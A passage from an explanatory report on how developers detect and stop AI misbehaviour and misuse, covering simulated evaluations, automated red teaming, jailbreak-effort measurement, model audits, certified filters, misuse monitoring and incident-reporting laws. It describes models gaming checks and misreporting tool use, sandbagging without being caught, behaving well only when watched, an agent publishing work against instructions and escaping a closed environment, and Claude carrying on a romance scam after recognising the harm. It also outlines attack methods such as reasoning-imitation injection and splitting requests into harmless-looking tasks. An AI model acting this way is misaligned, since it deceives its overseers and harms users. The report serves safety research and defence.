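| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in tests of ability |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The model labelled the simulation as a test slightly more often than it did real use, while features such as exam-style questions made traditional tests recognisable. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

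The forecasts were less impressive. OpenAI compared them with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. But the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

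The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Running the new model in an unrealistic setting therefore distorted the worst forecasts more than using conversations with an older model did.

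Tools are difficult to simulate because an agent may change files or contact outside services. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the relevant code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to tell simulated runs from real ones then picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it did so 11.6% of the time.

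Privacy limits which conversations a developer can use. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who had let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information. For its main forecasts, it left out temporary chats, conversations from business customers and requests from software that connects directly to its models, as well as conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Someone planning a fraud can refuse permission or use a temporary chat, so the sample may contain a smaller share of misuse than real use does.

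Outsiders usually have no such data. OpenAI tested whether they could instead apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing between them.

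The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show what happens when a user rewords a request after a refusal. Its results also depend on the accuracy of the model that counts the misbehaviour.

### Human misuse and the model's own conduct

Scoring errors affect every test, but the importance of realistic prompts and evaluation awareness depends on the kind of harm.

Tests for human misuse need requests that resemble those of attackers, because a random sample of ordinary conversations will contain few attacks. Evaluation awareness can distort the results here too, since a model that refuses more often in tests will seem better protected than it is. But any harmful reply that testers obtain is still valid evidence. Testers can also avoid many of the usual signs of a test by using the public product without announcing themselves, as GAO's investigators did.

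Ordinary tasks make the best tests when the concern is the model's own conduct, such as an agent publishing its work against instructions. Real conversations and records of agents' work are therefore a good source of test tasks. Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem in these tests because they measure what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked could pass all of them.

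Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that such a model might also behave well in most real use but misbehave where it thought nobody was keeping records, for example in a setting with sensitive data. Temporary chats and business accounts could be settings of this kind if the model can recognise them, and OpenAI left both out of its main simulation.

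## Other evidence that can be gathered before release

More human testing might not expose a model that misbehaves only when the context suggests that nobody is keeping records. Human testing is also slow and covers only what the testers think to try. Besides running uplift trials, developers can have one model attack another, measure how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard, inspect a model's internal activity and training data, or try to prove that the model cannot do certain things.

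### Attacks written by other models

An attacker model can write attacks far faster than a person can, and developers can train it on the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company built for internal use. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario, such as an agent reading a user's email, and states what the attacker can control and what counts as a successful attack.
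2. GPT-Red writes an attack, sees how the defender responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its task.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by recreating an earlier prompt injection contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both sides attacked GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made, which affects these figures. GPT-Red may have written better attacks or simply more of them, and either helps a developer who is looking for weaknesses.

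GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red started with these three goals and worked out how to achieve them. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack that was new to OpenAI, in which text imitates the model's own reasoning. Such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. These examples show that automation can find unfamiliar methods of attack, but they don't show that it can find unfamiliar harms.

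Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, measured how well an attacker model performs on goals it was not trained on. They took goals from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, and used some for training and others for the final test. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and criteria for success. The attacker, a much smaller model, then wrote attacks on a target, and a judge model applied the criteria. The attacker earned 1 point for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 if its output contained no usable attack.

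| Goals | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| New to the attacker | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training helped much less with new goals, although another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on them. Part of the gap between the two rows may come from the scoring, because a judge model scored the familiar goals, while garak's detectors, which mostly search for fixed patterns, scored the new ones.

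Successful attacks from the best of the trained attackers were slightly more alike, on average, than those from the untrained model. This fits the narrowing that *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found over repeated rounds. When the researchers added a reward for variety, some attackers became more varied and more successful on new goals, but other training runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

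The judge limits the search too, because an attacker learns to produce whatever earns a reward. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues used one of garak's detectors as the reward, and the attacker wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited quirks of the detector. In the main experiment, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero on some new goals because the instructions no longer matched the behaviour the detector checked. Someone who saw only the zeros might have concluded that the target was safe. An attacker whose judge reads only text would never learn to ask for the appeal from an invented charity, since a harmless-looking email would earn no reward.

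A model may also learn to resist one attacker better than others. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Its successor Astra failed on 0.21% of the indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. At that rate, an attacker making 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Gray Swan estimated 8.5% for 15 of its own attempts. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to test a model with attackers that its developer did not train it against.

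More computing power does not remove the need for people either. Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. With the blocking safeguards off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak completed 10.0% of the tasks, and this fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

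That zero applies to a single attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI improved it in response to the findings. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

If skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, testing whether a safeguard can fail reveals little. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Testers can measure whether it does take attackers that much time and effort.

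The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute does so. Its experts pose as attackers, look for a universal jailbreak, and record how long this takes and how reliably the jailbreak works. They had found one in every system they had tested, but the effort varied greatly. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse:

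| System | Expert time | What the experts used | Success rate of the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness | 98% |
| Later | Over 7 hours | A new, complex attack | 89% |

A red team that reported only whether it had succeeded would have given both systems the same result. The times show that the later system would stop a casual attacker who gives up after an hour, but not a group that can employ an expert for a week. A developer can compare these times with the attacker resources in its threat model.

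The institute describes the change as a 40-fold increase, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend. The time taken to find the second attack might also have depended on the expert. The earlier system took little time to break because its weakness was already public. The same could happen to the later system if somebody published the new attack, since other attackers might then need only a few minutes even if the first needed seven hours. A measurement of effort can therefore go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the system.

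The times also depend on the kind of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of request. A model can therefore look robust in its system card and still produce offensive output that people post soon after release. This may help explain why reporters so easily got scam emails from the models of companies that had tested heavily for biological weapons.

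More capable models do not automatically resist attacks better. In the institute's data, scores on ability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Companies' decisions seem to matter more, since some recent models took about half an hour to jailbreak and others about five hours. Models that anyone can download are harder to protect, because users can switch off the surrounding filters.

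The institute's blog had announced no second edition of the report by 26 October 2026, and the institute does not seem to have published directly comparable times for newer systems. The other evidence from 2026 is mixed:

- In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such techniques could reduce the expert time an attacker needs.
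- For GPT-5.6, the institute's hacking jailbreaks often took only hours. However, OpenAI had shown it the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the filters, which real attackers would not have.
- In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke much more cheaply.
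- For Astra, four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the model to keep its abilities. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and it added safeguards against them.

FAR.AI's and the institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely, since a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000. The institute's extra information, its skill or changes to the safeguards between tests probably account for much of the difference. Anyone estimating effort should state who attacked the system, what they knew and when they tested it.

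"No universal jailbreak below $14,000" is also a clean result. It shows that the attacks FAR.AI tried up to that cost did not work, but it doesn't show that $15,000 would be enough or that another team would need to spend as much. For Astra, OpenAI reports what the four organisations found but not how many hours they spent, so their clean result is harder to interpret.

Finally, the effort needed to defeat a safeguard differs from the effort needed to cause harm. The institute cautions that its success rates do not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. It expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

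### Looking inside the model and its training data

Every method described so far relies on finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Auditors with access to a model's inner workings may find signs of a problem without that prompt, and they can search the training data for its cause.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a model at Anthropic and tested whether people could find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates replies during training, by exploiting its flaws. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about these flaws, which included a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of the flaws and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also began to exploit flaws left out of this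 second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective instead of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and all three found the objective. The fourth, like most outside red teams, could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

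One of the tools available was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Some features correspond to an idea that people can recognise. An auditor can use them in three steps:

1. Find a reply that seems odd, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate.
2. See which features were active when the model wrote it, and read other texts that activate them to work out what they represent.
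3. Search the training data for related documents, then test the suspicion with new prompts.

The experiment is a positive control for auditing, since the researchers knew that the objective was there. It suggests that access helps, but only one team lacked access, and its failure could have had other causes. The objective was probably also easier to find than one that arises by accident, which may not be explained anywhere in the training data. Here, the training data included documents that openly described the flaws. In a follow-up study, the researchers found that the model could reveal what it had learned when prompted to write the user's side of the conversation, so inventive prompting can sometimes make up for a lack of access.

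A later experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, with less encouraging results. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Behavioural tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. The second team had access to the models' internal activity, so such access alone does not guarantee detection.

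Evidence that does not rely on a model's written reasoning matters more as that reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being caught, Astra was able to. OpenAI has seen this mainly in tests that push the model to evade monitoring, but concludes that auditors need techniques that do not depend on reading the reasoning.

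OpenAI has also begun to test whether models can do the auditing. A set of debugging problems from its own research includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover, without hints, misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that staff had found in real experiments. These problems arose naturally, so they are more realistic than a planted objective. Astra scored 78% on the debugging test, but most of the test consists of ordinary bugs, so the score is weak evidence of Astra's skill as an auditor.

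Training data can also provide evidence about what a model has not learned. If a developer removes detailed material on a dangerous subject before training, the model may never learn it, and a jailbreak can then extract less. In October 2026, the institute reported that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in protein models that anyone can download. It added that the protection might not survive further training, so inspecting the original data may not show what a model has learned if someone has since altered it.

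Auditors can raise a suspicion more easily than they can rule one out. They may not recognise what a feature represents, or their tools may miss it. A feature may also respond to something other than what its label suggests. For example, probes for evaluation awareness may respond to the style of exam questions. Inspection is also better suited to harm that originates in the model than to misuse by users. If a swindler asks for an ordinary fundraising email, the model's internal activity may look the same as it would for a real charity.

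### Mathematical guarantees

Unlike testing, a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs that nobody has tried. Existing proofs are limited to very small models or very narrow claims.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers, the type of network most language models use. The networks had one task, to pick the largest of several numbers. A proof was possible because the correct answer to that task has an exact definition, whereas no comparable formula defines a good answer to a question about vaccines.

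Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) offer a guarantee for filters in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It concerns attacks that add meaningless text to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognises it. Suppose that an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
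3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

One of the versions must be the original request without the added text. If the filter flags that request, no choice of 20 extra tokens can get it through. This guarantee covers every possible ending of that length, more than a tester could ever try.

The filter needs much more computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, it would have to check 166,751 versions. More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt. Above all, the guarantee does not cover rewording. The proof shows that a prompt the filter would flag cannot get past it through added text, but it does not show that the filter judges the original prompt correctly. If the filter misses a request for a scam email in a stage play, checking shorter versions may not help.

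Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers to support claims about safety with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

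The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million. But it holds only if the world model is accurate enough. A proof that an agent cannot send data out of a closed environment would be worthless if the world model left out a network connection.

For language models, the greatest difficulty is writing the specification to be proved, because "harmful" has no formal definition. A specification that prohibited the fraudulent charity appeal but allowed the real one would have to refer to whether the charity exists and what the sender intends. Developers could instead use something they can compute, such as a classifier's score, and might prove that no reply ever scores above a certain level, but the proof would be wrong about harm wherever the classifier was. The scoring programs that disagreed about the pirate story would each lead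 to a different proof.

This objection applies to some harms more than others. OpenAI's agent that published its work broke the rule to post results only on Slack, which engineers can state exactly. They could try to prove that the software around the agent blocks every other connection. This would not require proving anything about the model, which is much harder to reason about than an ordinary program. The proof would still depend on a correct description of the software and the computers it runs on, and the agent escaped by finding a weakness in an environment that was supposed to be closed.

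Proofs are therefore more promising for limits on what an agent can access than for limits on what a chatbot can write. Even a perfect barrier around the software would not stop a user from reading a harmful answer and acting on it.

### What each method can detect

The table compares the methods by the four meanings of "detect".

| Method | Shows that a behaviour can occur | Estimates how often it occurs | Finds every kind of harm | Shows that a behaviour is absent |
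|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | Yes, if the judge has scored the output correctly | Only for the attacker's own prompts | No; it searches for the goals it receives | No |
| Measuring the effort to defeat a safeguard | Yes, for the system tested | No; it measures how hard the harm is to obtain | No; testers choose the kinds of misuse | No; it shows only what a given effort failed to find |
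| Inspecting internals and training data | Sometimes, though auditors need to confirm a suspicion by testing behaviour | No | No, but it can reveal a problem that nobody had named in advance | No; the tools may have missed it |
| Mathematical proof | Only if the attempt produces a counterexample | It can set an upper limit if its assumptions are true | No; it covers only properties that someone has defined | Yes, for a precisely defined property and under stated assumptions |

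## Finding and stopping misuse after release

After release, a developer can see what attackers ask for instead of having to guess, as long as they use a service that the developer runs. Kaur knew of no public collection of real attacks, but OpenAI and Anthropic have private collections in their own traffic. The companies can use these to stop ongoing misuse and to write more realistic tests for their next models.

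### How a provider looks for misuse

A provider, the company that runs a model for its users, can look for misuse in four stages:

1. A classifier checks each exchange and either blocks the reply or flags it for later.
2. Other software looks for patterns across an account or a group of accounts, such as hundreds of near-identical emails.
3. Investigators read the flagged activity and try to work out what the user was doing.
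4. The provider bans the accounts, improves its classifiers and warns other companies or the authorities.

Leads can also come from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partner organisations and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

People have to check the flags because even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is a scam attempt, and that a detector flags 90% of scam attempts and 0.1% of harmless requests. In 10 million requests, it would flag:

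| | Number of requests | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scam attempts | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

That is about 111 false alarms for each true one, so less than 1% of flagged requests are likely to be scam attempts. If each flag took five minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding 90 scam attempts.

Catching more of the scams would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise 100 false alarms for each one. To raise only one false alarm per scam caught, the original detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 111,000 harmless requests.

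Counting flags by account works much better. Suppose every account sends 100 requests, and the 100 scam attempts come from five accounts that send 20 each. The provider investigates any account with at least five flags. A scammer's account would get 18 flags on average from its scam attempts and would almost certainly reach five. An honest account would have about a 1 in 14 million chance of reaching five if false alarms occurred at random.

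In practice, some users set off more false alarms than others. A company that trains its staff to recognise phishing, for example, could set off the detector every day. Swindlers can also spread their requests across many accounts so that none looks suspicious. In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. A provider therefore also needs to find links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses.

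A provider needs to be surer of misuse before it takes stronger action. Blocking one harmless reply is a small nuisance, so a classifier can block replies by itself. Banning a customer is more serious and usually deserves a person's attention.

### A scam run through dating apps

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy in-app coins once they ran out of free messages. The studio paid real people to make video calls, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine.

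A red team that scored replies would probably have missed this. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but carried on. A monitor that read the reasoning might have caught those cases.

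Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the studio. Most of the accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money users lost, so the measured effect is the number of people the apps reached.

The method was familiar, as Anthropic (2025) had already reported a romance-scam bot in August 2025. Monitoring revealed the scale of the new operation and how the studio divided the work. Claude held the conversations, while models from other companies suggested replies for the paid workers and made the pictures. Each company saw only its own part, which is a good reason for them to share warnings.

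A warning from another company can also start an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent romantic partners and forge documents. OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to contact people. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total.

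Monitoring has also confirmed a weakness that researchers had predicted. An Iranian user asked Claude for spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. Glukhov and colleagues described this technique in 2023. A test using only direct requests would have overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

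### A network of invented news sites

In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them.

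Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. One clue was visible only by comparing articles across sites. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The company placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure of how far propaganda spreads. In this case, the rating meant that the material had not spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

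In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reported a somewhat wider reach for a Russian campaign that promoted a supposed research institute. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three, which requires some sign of a real audience. The campaign's posts received few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote social media posts for the campaign but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

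In the earlier tests, NewsGuard got a false story from GPT-4 on every attempt, but thousands of articles from a similar model found hardly any readers. Finding readers seems to have been harder than generating the text. Anthropic also found people using Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, which already had an audience, and some of that text was broadcast. However, Anthropic says it stopped the news sites early, so their small readership doesn't show what they might have achieved with more time.

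### What monitoring misses

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Such reports also cannot include operations that nobody noticed.

Larger samples have the same gap. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Like any list of known cases, these accounts can show what the banned users were doing but not what share of hackers Anthropic caught. A provider could estimate its detection rate with a positive control, by having testers imitate scammers on the live service without telling the investigators. The estimate would apply only to scammers who behaved like the testers.

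Bans don't always keep people out either. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to models that refused less often. The platform reached Claude through a service that did not keep records of conversations, which left investigators with less to examine.

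None of these methods works on a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer, because there is no account to ban and no traffic for the developer to inspect. Criminals can also use a hosted model to help build a system that runs on a downloaded one. According to WPTV, OpenAI found users refining an automated phishing system in ChatGPT and planning to eventually run it on DeepSeek. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

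### Reports from outside testers

Monitoring usually detects a weakness only when someone exploits it. Outside testers may find it first, and developers can pay them to report it through a bug bounty. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, alongside an existing one for security flaws. For example, it covers attacks in which hidden text makes a user's agent leak private data, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

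That rule makes a report easier to check, but it leaves out attacks that could still be dangerous. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company runs private programmes for some of them. It now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, twice the earlier reward. Someone who got ChatGPT to write a scam email, as Reuters did, might not qualify under the public or private programmes, although OpenAI considers some other flaws case by case. The bounties therefore give testers most reason to look where OpenAI already expects serious harm.

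Testers also take a legal risk. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, points out that the terms of leading AI companies prohibit much outside safety research, so a tester could lose an account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes a HackerOne executive who says this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. It is unclear, for instance, whether getting a chatbot to write propaganda counts as security research.

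In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounties for other companies, announced a standard promise to protect researchers. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, so the promise protects only people who test the products of companies that have adopted it.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

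A jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, but testers may tell only one company or none. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors to change this:

- **A standard report.** Testers would record which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it breaks, and how often relevant prompts produce the harmful output.
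- **Better treatment of testers.** Companies would promise not to sue those who follow the rules, and would extend their bounties beyond security flaws.
- **A coordination centre.** It would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay that gave them time to fix the flaw, to the public.

The frequency requirement would be especially useful, since many published tests of chatbots leave this out.

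Parts of this proposal now exist. HackerOne's promise and OpenAI's safety bounty partly meet the second item, though neither company says the proposal prompted it. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a website that produces a standard report (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Users enter as few as six pieces of information, and the site suggests which organisations should receive the report.

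FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled flaws in ordinary software. Its experts review each report and, if they think it necessary, contact the affected companies. This is close to the proposed coordination centre, but each company still decides whether to fix the flaw.

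### Incident databases and legal duties

Incident databases record cases in which something has already gone wrong, whereas a flaw may never hurt anyone. These databases let developers learn from one another's failures as well as their own. Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and found that they used different categories and asked for different information. These differences make it hard to combine their records or tell whether two entries describe the same event.

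Several governments now require developers to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to the text on CounselStack, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

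California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A scam that only cost people money would probably not qualify. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

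The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) says covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. The European Commission published a form for this in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A code of practice asks providers to report "without undue delay". The code is voluntary, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

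New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The United States has no equivalent federal law. A bill in Congress would give developers seven days to report certain dangers, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, so developers would not have to wait until someone was hurt. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

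California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report. A reporting duty is therefore much more useful when the developer must also monitor its models for incidents.

### Starting with a small number of users

A developer can limit the damage from an unknown weakness by releasing a model in stages. If a new version seriously harmed 1 user in 100,000 each week, a full release to 500 million weekly users would harm 5,000 people in the first week. Releasing it to a random 1% of users would harm about 50, which may be enough to reveal the pattern. If the weakness harmed only 1 user in 100 million each week, the same trial would produce one case every 20 weeks on average, and the developer would probably miss it.

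Developers also have to measure the harmful behaviour they want to catch during a staged release. OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its small trial of a GPT-4o update because it measured whether users liked the new version.

The choice of early users also affects what a developer can find out. A random sample will include a few swindlers, so the developer can learn how they misuse the model. Carefully vetted partners are safer but will reveal little about criminal misuse. They may still expose faults that affect honest users, as well as misbehaviour by an agent itself. OpenAI's staff were the only users of its agent when the company discovered that the agent would publish work against instructions.

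Some developers restrict access for longer to keep a dangerous ability away from most people. Anthropic argues for this with the example of two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins. Its biological filter let most of their work through, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant any harm, but the same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison. It concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to "trusted" users.

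Checking who users are gives a provider some of the evidence missing from what they write. For example, the provider can confirm that someone works at a particular laboratory, but not what they intend to do. Vetting also doesn't help if customers pass on their access. Anthropic found resellers doing this on a large scale despite its ban on users in certain countries.

### When detection comes in time

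A provider often learns of misuse too late to protect the first victims, but stopping it can still prevent further harm, because many harms grow with time or depend on continued access to the model. If the dating apps had gone on reaching 25,000 new people every two weeks, stopping them after four weeks would have spared 92% of the people they would have reached in a year. The actual benefit depends on how soon the studio could start again with new accounts or another company's model.

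Propaganda usually takes time to build an audience, so investigators have a chance to intervene. Developers can also reverse some faults in the model itself, as OpenAI did by withdrawing the sycophantic update, although the model had already given some users bad advice.

Stopping misuse is much less effective once a user has received something they can keep. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and banned its accounts. By then, the group had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

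Harm can sometimes still be prevented after a model has given someone dangerous instructions. Someone with a recipe for a biological weapon may still need months of laboratory work, during which the police could stop them, though many poisons take far less time to prepare. Banning the user would not be enough, so the provider would have to notice the conversation and tell the authorities. OpenAI reportedly did not do this for the users who asked for poisons and biological weapons.

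The provider has the least room for error when a single answer is enough to cause permanent harm. In those cases it has to block the answer before the user sees it, and it needs good evidence before release that the block will work.

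## Combining the evidence into a case for release

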